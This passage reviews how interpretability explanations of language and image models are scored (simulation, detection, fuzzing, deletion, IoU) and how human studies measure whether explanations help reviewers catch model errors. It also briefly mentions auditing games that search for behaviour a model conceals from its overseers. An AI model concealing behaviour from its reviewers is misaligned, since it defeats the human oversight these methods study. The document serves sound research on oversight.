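Here aₜ is the actual activation at token t, pₜ is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages over all tokens in the test passages. Suppose a neuron's activations on the words "were forced to retreat" are 0, 2, 0 and 6, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 0 and 10 from the description "words about retreating". The correlation is 40/√(24 × 75), or about 0.94. The simulator missed "forced" and overestimated "retreat", but the correlation depends on the pattern of the predictions, not their scale.

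Most of GPT-4's descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI's web page of the same title reports that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting. The test also made high scores easier to get. Neurons are rarely active, so researchers often test on a mixture of random passages and the passages with the highest activations. A description can then score well without covering the weaker activations in between.

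Bills and colleagues regarded a different score as the gold standard, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes. While GPT-2 runs, a program replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how far the model's predictions of the next token shift:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D(simulated) is the size of this shift, and D(average) is the shift when the program inserts the neuron's average activation instead. A score of 1 means that the simulated neuron can perfectly replace the real one. This score is better than the correlation but takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

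Later work casts doubt on that link too. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether GPT-4's descriptions correctly identify which text activates a neuron and what the neuron causes. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates. Paulo and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the scores don't measure how well a description predicts the effect of changing a neuron.

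Paulo and colleagues also wanted a cheaper test that included more passages in which the feature is inactive. An SAE feature is active in a tiny fraction of text, so they argued that a description should mainly separate the passages that activate the feature from those that don't. In their detection test, the scorer, a language model, uses only the description to judge which passages activate the feature. In their fuzzing test, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens are the ones on which the feature is active.

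Take the feature that responds to words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. A fuzzing item might be "the army was forced to «retreat»". The mark is on a token that activates the feature, so the right answer is yes. In "frozen «pizzas», snacks", the mark is on a token that doesn't, so the right answer is no. The score is the scorer's balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of correctly marked items accepted + share of wrongly marked items rejected)

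Suppose the scorer is given 20 correctly marked items and 5 wrongly marked ones. If it accepts 18 of the 20 and rejects 3 of the 5, its balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.90 + 0.60), or 0.75. A scorer that accepted every item would be right on 80% of them, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, no better than guessing. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, uses this formula for its fuzzing scores.

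EleutherAI, the research group behind these tests, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with its software, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

Detection and fuzzing scores can disagree. If a feature is active on the word "the" only in legal documents, the description "the word 'the'" would score well on fuzzing but poorly on detection, because nearly every passage contains the word. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score.

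They also compared the scores with human ratings of how well 81 descriptions fitted passages of text. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. It was 0.32 for a score that takes less compute and measures how similar a description and a passage are in meaning. The first three scores therefore correlate fairly well with human judgments of whether a description fits. But the raters weren't looking for a model's errors, so their ratings are at best another surrogate for oversight outcomes.

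All of these scores depend on the text that activates a feature, so they can miss how the feature affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model write words associated with reputation, although the text that activates it follows no simple pattern. Its detection score was 0.6, not much better than guessing. They propose a separate score for such features, based on how the model's output changes when someone alters the feature. A reviewer who wants to know why a model wrote something might learn more from this feature than from many with high detection scores.

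*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of detection among its eight automated measures for comparing SAEs. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the steps. A language model writes a description of a feature from 15 passages that activate it, each 21 tokens long. It then predicts which of 14 other passages activate the feature. Two of these 14 contain some of the feature's highest activations, two contain weaker ones, and ten come from random places in the text. The score is the share of the 14 predictions that are correct, averaged over many features.

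This is ordinary accuracy and not balanced accuracy, which makes a difference. If the feature is inactive in all ten random passages, a language model that answered "inactive" every time would score 10/14, or 71%. So 0.75 is a respectable fuzzing score but close to worthless in SAEBench. (Two other scores, intruder detection and the Machine Interpretability Score, rate a feature without any written description.)

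### Scores for feature attribution

The deletion score tests whether an attribution identifies the parts of an input that the model relies on. A program removes parts of an image, starting with those the attribution ranks highest. After each removal, it records the model's probability for its original answer. If the attribution is right, this probability should fall quickly.

For example, suppose a model is 90% sure that an image shows a wolf, and the program removes a quarter of the image at a time. With one attribution, the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3 after the first step and then to 0.1, where it stays. With another, it falls more slowly, to 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and finally 0.1. The score is the area under this curve, which is 0.25 for the first attribution and 0.60 for the second, so the first is better. For the insertion score, the program instead starts from a blank or blurred image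 and restores the most credited parts first, so a larger area is better.

Both scores have a weakness. An image with holes in it looks unlike any image in the model's training data, so the probability may fall because the image is strange rather than because the program removed what mattered.

Other scores compare the attribution with an object that a person has outlined. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that the highlighted region and the object share by the area that they cover together:

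IoU = |highlighted ∩ object| / |highlighted ∪ object|

If the attribution highlights 200 pixels, the object covers 300 and they overlap on 100, the IoU is 100/400, or 0.25. The Pointing Game uses only the point with the highest attribution. It counts a hit if this point lies on the object, and the score is the proportion of hits.

Measuring overlap can penalize an accurate attribution, as with the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the photograph. An accurate attribution highlights the snow, and seeing this helped students spot the flaw. It would get a good deletion score, because removing the snow changes the answer, but an IoU near zero and a miss in the Pointing Game, because the snow isn't part of the wolf. An attribution that wrongly highlighted the wolf would hide the flaw but score well on IoU and the Pointing Game.

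Overlap is a reasonable test when the model relies on the object. When it relies on something else, a low score could mean that either the attribution or the model is bad, and a reviewer can't tell which from the score. This is a serious fault for oversight, because reviewers most need to see the cases where the model relies on the wrong thing.

### What a high score means

| Score | Meaning of a good result |
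|---|---|
| Simulation | The description predicts how active the feature is at each token |
| Detection, including SAEBench's version | The description predicts which passages activate the feature |
| Fuzzing | The description identifies the tokens that activate the feature |
| Deletion | The model's answer changes soon after the credited parts disappear |
| Insertion | The model's answer returns soon after the credited parts reappear |
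| IoU | The highlighted region matches the labelled object |
| Pointing Game | The point with the most credit lies on the labelled object |

None of these scores measures whether a person caught an error. Suppose a model gives the wrong year for a treaty, and the explanation beside its answer lists an active feature described as "dates in diplomatic history". The description could get perfect scores for simulation, detection and fuzzing without giving the reviewer any hint that the year is wrong. Calculating the scores doesn't require knowing whether the model's answer was right.

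### Does the score measure the explanation?

Before asking whether explanation scores predict oversight outcomes, researchers need to check that the scores respond to what they are meant to measure. Laboratories check a cholesterol test in a similar way, by running a blank sample that should give a reading near zero. An explanation score should fall when the model has learned nothing worth explaining or when the explanation belongs to a different feature.

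In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the check on untrained and randomized versions of Pythia, a family of open language models. The models ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training). In one version of each model, they replaced every parameter with a random number. In another, they kept only the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual tokens, and randomized the rest. A third version was the model as it stood before training.

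Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations of every version. Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, then wrote descriptions for 100 features from each SAE and scored them in fuzzing tests. As a control, the researchers also ran the trained models with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word had a different input vector each time it appeared.

In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while those for the noise version stayed near chance. The trained and randomised versions were easier to tell apart in the smallest model. Heap and colleagues repeated the experiment in two of the models with ten times as much training text for the SAEs and got similar results.

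Their examples suggest why the scores were so close. One feature of a randomised model was active on the word "small", and Llama described it as covering adjectives of size. That description is roughly right, so a scorer can use it to judge whether the marks are in the right place. Even a random network gives the same word a similar internal representation each time, so an SAE can find features for single words. Features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of tokens in the trained models, but not in the randomised ones.

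The fuzzing scores may have been accurate about the descriptions, but a high average doesn't show that the SAE has found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues limit their claim in the same way, and say that SAEs may well capture more in trained models. They also found that a simple measure of how many different tokens activate a feature did separate the trained models from the randomised ones.

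Single-word features are of little use to a reviewer, who can already see whether an answer contains a word such as "small". Descriptions of these features can raise an SAE's average score without helping anyone find an error.

### Scores that don't need the explanation

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, checked whether someone could get a good fuzzing score without the description. The study used results stored on Neuronpedia, where a typical test has 20 correctly marked items and 5 wrongly marked ones. In a correctly marked item, the software marks the tokens where the feature reaches at least 30% of its peak in that passage. In every wrongly marked item, it marks the same number of tokens, which is the average number with any activity in the active passages, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens, so the wrongly marked items have more marks, 3.6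 on average compared with 1.9.

Anyone who knows how many marks the wrong items carry can therefore answer by counting. For one feature of GPT-2, every wrong item had two marks and every right item had one, so counting gave the correct answer on all 25. Across 500 features, counting reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the language models didn't have the number of marks on the wrong items. Chen also tried a rule that doesn't need this number. It rejects the items with the most marks in each test and accepts the rest. On 500 new features, this rule scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. For Gemma, a newer model, Chen had only 27 stored tests, and the comparison was inconclusive.

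OpenAI's data for simulation has a similar weakness. The files list the five passages with the highest activations first. A rule that uses only this order, predicting activity throughout those five passages and nowhere else, had an average correlation of 0.227 with the actual activations of 400 neurons. GPT-4's simulations, which used the description of each neuron, averaged 0.160. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the passages, so it couldn't have exploited it.

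Chen proposes a standard that would rule out such cases. Let S(e) be the score with the real description e, S(ẽ) the score with a shuffled description ẽ that belongs to another feature, and R the best result of any rule that uses only the way the items were built. The score is evidence about the description only if

S(e) > R and S(ẽ) ≤ R.

The stored fuzzing scores fail because R is higher than S(e). The language models may not have been counting marks, however, since Chen found that they accepted correctly marked items about as often when those items had as many marks as the wrong ones. Chen then rebuilt the tests so that right and wrong items followed the same pattern of marks. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, no better than guessing, while the score from Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001. The old scores may therefore have been roughly right, but the old items weren't enough to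 establish that.

For 49 features, Chen cut 64-token passages from web pages at random positions, so that a token's place in the passage gave no clue to its activation. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, simulated the activations. The average correlation between simulated and actual activations was 0.331 with the real description and 0.013 with a shuffled one. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, reached 0.194 and 0.019. Both models were clearly using the descriptions, though a correlation of 0.331 corresponds to only about 11% of the variation in activations. Jev's lead was less secure over a benchmark that used each passage's average activation, which reached 0.166.

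### What the flaws do to comparisons

When a team uses scores to choose between methods, the ranking matters more than the absolute scores, and Chen did not show that any published ranking was wrong. The 49 features ranked similarly by Jev's scores on the stored passages and on the cleaner ones, with a rank correlation of 0.73. In one published comparison of two SAEs, the larger one scored 0.03 higher in fuzzing, and removing the clues from the marks changed that gap by only 0.004.

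That is reassuring but not conclusive. When Chen planted a clue in half of the features, the test for harm to the rankings missed it in all 200 attempts, so the test could also have missed a real distortion of similar size.

The level of a score is much less reliable. Jev scored 0.084 higher on passages of 17 tokens than on passages of 64, for the same features and descriptions. Chen also cites van der Ben and colleagues, who found that the settings of the scoring software affected scores more than the design of the SAE did, and that fuzzing was the least stable measure. This makes it harder to use a surrogate threshold effect. If a method has to raise the score by 26 points before a team can expect reviewers to benefit, a change in passage length could account for a good part of that rise. Every experiment behind the threshold, and every later use of it, would need the same scorer, passage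 length and way of choosing items.

Chen recommends that researchers cut passages at random positions, give right and wrong items the same pattern of marks, and report each score alongside that of the best rule that ignores the explanation. These changes are easy to make, and there is little reason not to adopt them.

Detection tests would also improve if their inactive passages were harder to tell from the active ones. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, grades the evidence for a feature's description. The evidence is weak if the description fits some selected passages, and moderate if it predicts activity in new passages, both active and inactive. Stronger evidence requires counterexamples, inactive passages that resemble the active ones, and a check that the description doesn't fit similar features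 equally well. A detection test with random inactive passages therefore provides moderate evidence at best. If a feature is active on passages about contract disputes, the description "legal language" might easily separate them from random web text, but it would fail to separate them from passages about criminal law.

### Diagnoses by experts and from scores alone

Kim and colleagues compared scores with expert judgement on a related task, which was to find bad features and bad descriptions. Three researchers with experience in interpretability used the DECODE software to examine an SAE with 16,384 features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 model. They sorted the features into five categories:

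- The descriptions fit the feature.
- The descriptions miss a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix.
- The descriptions miss the context, such as a topic or tone.
- The feature is noisy, meaning that it responds to passages with nothing in common.
- Two features divide one concept between them at an arbitrary boundary.

In about two hours, each expert gave a final category to 85 to 106 features by hand. A classifier then used these judgements to label the rest. For comparison, Kim and colleagues assigned labels automatically, using fixed cut-offs for explanation scores and for similarity between features.

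To grade both, one of the paper's authors labelled by hand the 233 features that at least one expert had judged. The author didn't see the experts' labels but did consult labels and reasons from a language model. The measure was macro-F1, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of assigned labels that are right for each category, then averages the scores over the five categories. A perfect set of labels would score 1.

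The automatic labels reached 0.36. The individual experts' figures were only slightly higher, at 0.37 to 0.41, but most of the labels counted in them came from the classifier. The experts' hand-assigned labels reached 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifier's reached only 0.23 to 0.29. When Kim and colleagues combined all three experts' work, so that each of the 233 features had at least one hand-assigned label, the figure was 0.62.

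In this study, the experts caught far more of the noisy features than the automatic labels did, but they also rejected more of the good ones. The automatic labels identified only 10% of the noisy features and classed 58% of them as well explained, while the experts, with the help of their classifiers, identified 67% to 87%. However, the experts recognised only 55% to 75% of the well-explained features, against 84% for the automatic labels, and they found fewer of the arbitrary splits.

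Some of the gap may come from the cut-off. Kim and colleagues passed a feature if its average score was above 0.35, although guessing would give about 0.5 on each of the scores they used. A stricter cut-off might have caught more noisy features but also rejected more good ones. One person assigned the reference labels with a language model's help, and the software had steered the experts towards ambiguous features. The study is better evidence about the kinds of errors in the scores than about how often they occur.

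Of the three experts, one disregarded the scores, another said they hardly influenced any decision, and the third consulted them but never changed a judgement because of them. One expert found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Both features' descriptions were accurate, and the expert noticed the arbitrary split only by reading the passages for the two features side by side.

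These experts were judging features and descriptions rather than looking for errors in a model's answers. They also had more information than most reviewers would. One expert, who could see no pattern in a feature's passages, took the idea of "careful examination of records" from the descriptions. The expert then reread the passages, found several that didn't match and rejected the descriptions. A reviewer who saw only that phrase beside an answer would have had no reason to doubt the description.

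## How success at catching errors is measured

Reviewers who check a model's answers face the same trade-off as the experts who judged SAE features. Stricter checking rejects more wrong answers but also more right ones. An oversight study therefore needs both right and wrong answers, and the researchers must know which are which. The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that reviewers reject, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that they reject. The catch rate alone is not enough to measure success, because a reviewer who rejects every answer has a catch rate of 100%.

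### Catches, false alarms and d-prime

Suppose that reviewers check 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. Explanations make the reviewers more suspicious, so they reject more answers of both kinds.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Right answers rejected | 16 of 80 (20%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| d′ | 1.09 | 1.09 |

With the explanations, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate both rose by 20 points, and two-thirds of the answers that reviewers now reject are right. Counting only catches would make the explanations look helpful.

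The measure in the last row, d-prime (d′), comes from signal detection theory, a psychological account of how people tell a signal from noise. It assumes that every answer strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious, and that the reviewer rejects those above some threshold. Wrong answers seem more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. d′ is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give formulas for d′ and for the threshold, c:

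d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the catch rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve (z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84). d′ is 1.09 both without explanations, 0.25 − (−0.84), and with them, 0.84 − (−0.25). Only the threshold changed, from 0.29 to −0.29. If catches had risen to 80% while false alarms stayed at 20%, d′ would have been 1.68.

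A lower threshold can still be worth having. In the example, four more catches cost 16 more false alarms, so the change pays off if missing an error is more than four times as bad as rejecting a right answer. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the general rule. A reviewer should reject an answer when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one:

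β* = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)]

V_CR and V_H are the values of accepting a right answer and catching a wrong one, and C_FA and C_M are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. With 80 right answers to 20 wrong ones, a miss ten times as costly as a false alarm, and both values set to zero, β* is 4 × 1/10, or 0.4. The reviewer should reject even some answers that look more right than wrong. But a manager could get the same shift just by telling reviewers to be stricter, so an explanation method has to improve d′ to offer something an instruction can't.

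d′ needs a small correction when a test contains few errors. A reviewer who catches all five errors has a catch rate of 1, for which z is infinite. The usual correction is to add one half to the number of catches and one to the number of errors, which gives a rate of 5.5/6, or 0.92.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, also treats monitoring as signal detection, in which people search for cues that something is wrong. But experiments don't always use d′ to measure how well people detect the AI's errors. Benk and Miller asked 290 people to judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. A "hit" meant finding a theme that was there, so d′ measured skill at detecting themes rather than at catching the AI's mistakes.

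The version of the AI's help significantly affected the threshold, c, but not accuracy or d′. Compared with no AI, a recommendation alone lowered c by 0.19 and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34, so people needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge had no effect on the threshold.

### Uplift over no explanation

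Uplift is the gain in success from having a tool. Barez and colleagues define two versions for explanations, which they call explanation utility and debugging utility:

prediction uplift = P(correct prediction | explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

debugging uplift = P(error fixed | explanation) − P(error fixed | no explanation)

In one task, people predict what the model will do on new inputs, and in another they find and fix its errors. If people fix 45% of errors with explanations and 30% without, the debugging uplift is 15 percentage points.

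Debugging uplift is much closer to oversight, but it omits false alarms. The formula doesn't penalize someone who "repairs" many answers that were already right. It also combines noticing an error with knowing how to fix it, although a reviewer who can only send a bad answer back has still done the job. For oversight, researchers could report the uplift in catches, false alarms and d′ side by side. In the worked example, catches and false alarms would each rise by 20 points, and d′ would not change.

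Barez and colleagues add that expertise can confound the results, since an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may be opaque to a doctor, and vice versa. Uplift therefore depends on the kind of reviewer as well as the method.

### Outcomes nearer to and further from oversight

Studies of explanations measure many other things under the name of usefulness. The table starts with the outcome furthest from real oversight.

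| Outcome | What participants do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction and trust | Rate the explanation or the model | People misjudge what helps them |
| Predicting the model's output | Say what the model will answer | They may not notice that the answer is wrong |
| Spotting a wrong output | Accept or reject a single answer | The errors may be easier than those in real use |
| Finding a systematic flaw | Work out what the model wrongly relies on | Researchers usually planted the flaw |
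| Uncovering concealed misbehaviour | Find out what a model is hiding | Few cases exist, and researchers built them |

The last three are all oversight outcomes as defined here. They differ in how easily the fault would escape an ordinary check. Someone who knows the subject can spot a wrong date, whereas a model that conceals its behaviour may give no wrong answers while anyone is looking. (Researchers study this with auditing games, in which teams search a model for a behaviour that its trainers hid there.)

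Much of the research uses measures near the top of the table. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies. Of these, 31 measured trust and 15 measured whether people could detect undesired behaviour, though many of the 15 recorded only whether people perceived a model as unfair. About half of the papers that compared trust with and without explanations found that explanations raised it, which helps oversight only if the model deserves the trust.

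Prediction is harder to dismiss as a measure, because people who can predict a model presumably understand something about it. But whether explanations seem to help can depend on the exact task. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), 173 people tried to predict a model's judgements of written reviews, and none of the explanations helped. Some of the same explanations helped people edit the reviews to make the model less confident.

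Shen and Huang's 2020 paper, *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, describes two experiments in which a total of 150 crowd workers did a prediction task that looks like error detection. The workers saw a photograph, its correct label and a notice that an image classifier had got it wrong, and then picked the classifier's wrong label from five options. Some also saw heatmaps of the regions that had most influenced the classifier. In the first experiment, accuracy was 81% without heatmaps and 73% with them. In the second, which used the same photographs in both conditions and separate groups of workers, accuracy was 73% without heatmaps and 63% with them.

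That is a prediction uplift of about −10 points. The loss was 18 points for errors in which the classifier had relied on the background, such as answering "shower curtain" because the image showed a bathroom. Participants in these experiments didn't have to notice errors, because the instructions stated that the label was wrong. The same heatmaps might still have helped someone who didn't know that.

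### When the easier measures mislead

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment that Schuff and colleagues cited against user ratings. It tested both of the more distant outcomes. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, with a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Its explanations were either examples of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised, and each participant who received explanations saw both kinds.

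In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. Most (58%) had more trust in the AI that gave examples, and 62% would rather have used it.

In the actual task, 102 people made the judgement about fat themselves. Some had no AI, some had its recommendation alone, and the rest had its recommendation with explanations, given as examples or ingredient lists. This time 65% had more trust in the AI with ingredient lists, and 63% preferred it. But when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with examples and 48% with ingredient lists. When the AI was right, they answered correctly 78% of the time with examples and 81% with ingredient lists, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

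Because there were only two possible answers, these figures can be converted into rates of catches and false alarms. With examples, people rejected 63% of the AI's wrong recommendations and 22% of its right ones, for a d′ of about 1.10. With ingredient lists, they rejected 48% and 19%, for a d′ of about 0.83. The proxy task showed no meaningful difference in accuracy between the two, and users of the real system preferred ingredient lists, so neither measure would have led a team to choose examples.

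Buçinca and colleagues think the proxy task failed because it forced people to study the explanations, which they could ignore when making their own decisions. This fits a follow-up in which 11 people did the actual task while thinking aloud, which probably made them attend to the explanations. Eight of them preferred the examples, as people in the proxy task had. The main experiments covered only one subject and two kinds of explanation, but repeating them gave the same main results.

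### Do explanations help people catch errors?

The best-known negative result is *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020). They noticed that in earlier experiments where explanations improved people's accuracy, the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI 75%, and the AI alone 87%. Anything that persuades people to agree with such an AI will raise their accuracy, even if they never catch one of its errors.

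To remove this advantage, they chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The 1,626 recruits judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school admission test. The control group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and the other groups also saw explanations. People working with the AI were more accurate than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89% in the control group and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer.

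In the beer reviews and the admission test, explanations of the AI's chosen answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. In the book reviews, these explanations raised accuracy by 5 points when the AI was wrong, possibly because its errors there were obvious to most people. Even explanations written by people did not significantly improve overall accuracy.

A natural remedy is to give people the case against an answer as well as the case for it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) concludes from earlier experiments that such contrastive explanations make people accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones, as in the worked example.

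*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, and explanations clearly helped in one of them. Factory workers at Siemens inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects, and 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Both experiments randomly assigned participants to see the AI's score for each image either alone or with a heatmap of the regions behind the score.

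| | Wrong predictions overruled | Right predictions overruled | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 86.4% | 6.5% | 2.6 |
| Factory workers, score and heatmap | 96.9% | 1.4% | 4.1 |
| Radiologists, score only | 57.7% | 27.6% | 0.8 |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 50.8% | 17.9% | 0.9 |

The d′ values are calculated from the group averages. The factory workers caught more errors with fewer false alarms and took no longer. The heatmaps may have worked so well for them because they also had a picture of a faultless product, so they could compare the highlighted spot with what should have been there.

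The radiologists' overall accuracy also improved, from 79.1% to 83.8% when healthy and diseased lungs count equally. They improved because they agreed with the AI more often when it was right, but they overruled fewer of its wrong predictions. Senoner and colleagues count both experiments as successes, which is fair if the aim is accurate diagnosis, but the second result is at best mixed if the radiologists are there to catch the AI's mistakes.

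### Finding a flaw in the model

Two older studies asked people to judge a whole model instead of single answers. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw a model's predictions with feature attributions and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for sale. One model had learned to rely on photo backgrounds, and the attributions highlighted them. That model's median ratings were 2 or 3, depending on the attribution method, compared with 3 or 4 for a sound model. Most testers noticed that the highlights were in the wrong place, but some recommended the model anyway. Testers rejected other faulty models more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong.

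That study had no group without explanations. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues included one in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), which had 200 participants and used the same scale. They told only some participants that the model might rely on an irrelevant signal. Among those who weren't told, the median rating of the flawed model was 4 without explanations and 3 with each of three explanation methods. A rating of 3 is neutral, so the explanations made people hesitate but didn't lead them to reject the model.

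A study needs to include a sound model to show whether people distrust the flawed model in particular or are suspicious of both. With feature attribution, the sound model kept its median rating of 4, so people distinguished the two models slightly. When the explanation was a list of the training examples that had most influenced the model, both models got a 3, which suggests general suspicion. Among participants who knew about the possible signal, only one method brought the flawed model's rating below 3. That method measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names, so the user must already suspect the right concept. The students who spotted the snow behind the wolves had an easier task, because the flaw was easy to see in a handful of pictures.

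### Evidence from many studies

Most of these experiments are several years old and used image classifiers or small language models, but later summaries are not much more encouraging. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but showing explanations with the AI's predictions did not improve it more than showing the predictions alone. The paper reports that explanations tend to make people follow advice more without helping them tell good advice from bad.

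Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found a possible exception. They re-analysed 74 studies from a 2024 meta-analysis, comparing people working with an AI to either the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. With explanations but no feedback on the right answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, but the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). People may learn from feedback to recognise when an explanation is a warning sign.

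The evidence for this is weak, because only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback and none assigned it at random. A person and an AI together can also outperform either one alone without any help from the explanations, as in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, who told participants after each answer whether it was right. In real oversight, reviewers may not learn the right answer for months, if ever.

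### A fair control group

To isolate the effect of an explanation, the control group should see the model's output without the explanation, with everything else the same. If the control group had no AI, the measured effect would also include the benefit of seeing the output. In the meal experiment, people were right 46% of the time with no AI, 68% with an AI's recommendation and 74% with explanations as well, so the explanations added only 6 points of the 28-point rise. If the model normally reports its confidence, the control group should see that too.

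Explanation methods need to be compared with no explanation as well as with each other. Rong and colleagues point out that if methods are compared only with each other, one will always win, even if none is better than no explanation. They also suggest random explanations as another baseline, to show whether people benefit from the content or merely slow down when there is something extra to read.

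The reviewers and the answers they check should also be comparable with and without explanations. A reviewer's first check of an answer would influence a second, so researchers can randomly give each reviewer explanations for half of the answers and swap the halves for other reviewers. Every answer then appears in both conditions, and differences in reviewers' skill largely cancel out. Reviewers may apply what they learn from the explanations to the answers without them, which would hide part of the benefit. Using a separate group of reviewers for each condition avoids this but requires more people.

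Reviewers with and without explanations also need equal time, because reading an explanation takes time that could be spent checking the answer. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, while those who saw only a recommendation took 28.9. If reviewers with explanations took that much longer and caught more errors, the extra time alone might explain the difference. Researchers can give both groups the same total time, as Senoner and colleagues did with a limit of 35 minutes, and record how long each decision takes.

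## Studies that measured both the score and the people

Few researchers have tested the same explanations both with an automated score and with people. Their results range from almost perfect agreement to none, depending largely on what the participants had to do.

### Simplified tasks

Some of the closest agreement between scores and people comes from image models. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced the Machine Interpretability Score, which rates how easily someone can tell what a unit of an image model (a neuron or a group of neurons) responds to. The score imitates a test in which a person sees some images that activate the unit strongly and others that barely activate it, then picks which of two new images activates it more. To calculate the score, a program does the same task by measuring which new image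 looks more like the strongly activating ones.

The human results came from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), which reports an experiment with more than 130,000 responses. About 30 people judged each of 767 units. Across these units, the correlation between the score and people's accuracy was 0.80. Zimmermann and colleagues put the highest possible correlation at about 0.82, because 30 answers give only a rough estimate of how hard a unit is. When they averaged over units to compare the nine models in the experiment, the correlation was 0.98.

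They also tested the score on units that nobody had judged. In each of two models, they picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and 236 new participants did the matching task. People were most accurate on the high-scoring units and least accurate on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. Because the score predicted this result in advance, it is stronger evidence than a correlation in existing data. No other score in this section has passed such a test.

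The 0.80 figure is an individual-level association, because it comes from comparing units. The 0.98 figure looks more like a trial-level association, but it comes from comparing models, so a developer can't infer from it whether a new explanation method that raises the score would help people more. Matching images is also a very different task from catching a model's errors.

People can sometimes answer the matching task correctly without understanding the unit. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the task for two of the nine models but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60% of the time for ResNet-50 and 54% for ViT-B/32, because they could rule out the image that resembled the weakly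 activating ones. ResNet-50 had seemed easier to interpret in the original experiment, where people were right 83% of the time for it and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the order, leaving 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 for ViT-B/32. A program that compares the same images might take the same shortcut, and part of its agreement with people would then have nothing to do with understanding the unit.

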